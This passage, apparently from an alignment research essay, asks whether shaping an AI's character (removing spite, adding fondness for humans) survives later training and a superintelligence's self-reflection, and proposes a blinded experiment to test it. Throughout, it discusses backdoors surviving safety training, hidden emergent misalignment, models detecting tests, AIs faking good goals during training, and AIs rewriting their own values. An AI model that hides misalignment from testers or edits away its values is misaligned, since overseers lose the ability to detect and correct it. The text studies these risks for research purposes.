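An improved character helps little if the next stage of training removes it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, so some planted behaviour lasts. Stastny's backdoors were less reliable, and further training on unusual data often removed them completely. Redwood Research cites evidence that values from pretraining can survive later stages, but also that they may not carry over to new environments.

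Tests can also miss a trait that is still there. One way to prevent emergent misalignment is to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is what the user wants, so that it does not come to see itself as malicious. Models trained this way look normal on ordinary questions. But in later experiments, they gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the training prompts, even if the question was innocent. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on a dataset that had seemed harmless in earlier tests.

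The results of these experiments can be explained without assuming that the model is hiding anything. But newer models increasingly know when they are being tested, which could make the gap between their test results and their real behaviour much wider. Anthropic's finding that principles generalise further than examples is encouraging, but its tests were also fictional dilemmas that a capable model might recognise as tests.

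### Whether a superintelligence would keep its character

Macé and colleagues explain why the timing of an intervention might matter. A model may pick up crude motives early in training that settle into lasting goals, after which it behaves well only to protect those goals. Developers would then have to act before the motives settled and predict what they would become. Alternatively, the order of training may hardly matter, and the reward and the model's own tendencies may determine the result. Developers could then choose a reward that does not favour spite, but this would fail if training naturally produced AIs that only pretended to share the intended goal.

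Even a trait that lasted through training might disappear once the AI reflected on its own values. People sometimes abandon values they grew up with after reflecting on them, and a superintelligence could reflect far more thoroughly and also rewrite itself. It might see a slight fondness for humans as a leftover from training and remove it.

Macé and colleagues also rely on the usual reply, which is that agents try to preserve their goals. An AI that cared about humans would expect them to be worse off if it stopped caring, so it would have a reason to keep caring.

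The reply is convincing only for traits the AI really values when it gains the power to change itself. It does not apply to habits the AI doesn't care about, or to kindness it faked to get through training. Current models also seem to have many loosely connected tendencies that can conflict, and a weak one might be lost when the AI resolved those conflicts. The same reasoning applies to bad traits, so an AI that was spiteful at that moment might stay spiteful forever.

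Removing spite therefore looks more likely to work than adding fondness. An AI without spite has no added trait that reflection could erase, though it might still choose to become spiteful to gain an advantage in bargaining. A slight fondness has to survive every later change, and the AI must keep interpreting it in a way that humans would welcome.

### An experiment that would test the premise

Researchers could combine in one experiment the parts they have so far tried separately. They would start with many copies of a partly trained model and give half of them training meant to prevent spite, such as documents about fair dealing and games in which both players can win. All the copies would then get the same long reinforcement learning on tasks that sometimes reward cheating, so that misalignment would arise without a planted trigger.

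Testers who did not know which models had received the extra training would then put the models in disputes where each could give something up to hurt a rival. Some of these would have to be low-stakes disputes that the models had good reason to think were real. Each model would then help train its successor, which the testers would also examine. The team would repeat this with larger and larger models.

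The premise that developers can shape an AI's character without aligning it would gain strong support if the treated models were just as misaligned as untreated ones but clearly less spiteful, and if this difference persisted in their successors and did not shrink as the models grew. If it shrank steadily, pessimists would have good reason to stop relying on these fallbacks. Even a good result would have to be extrapolated to a superintelligence, because nobody could safely run the same test on one.
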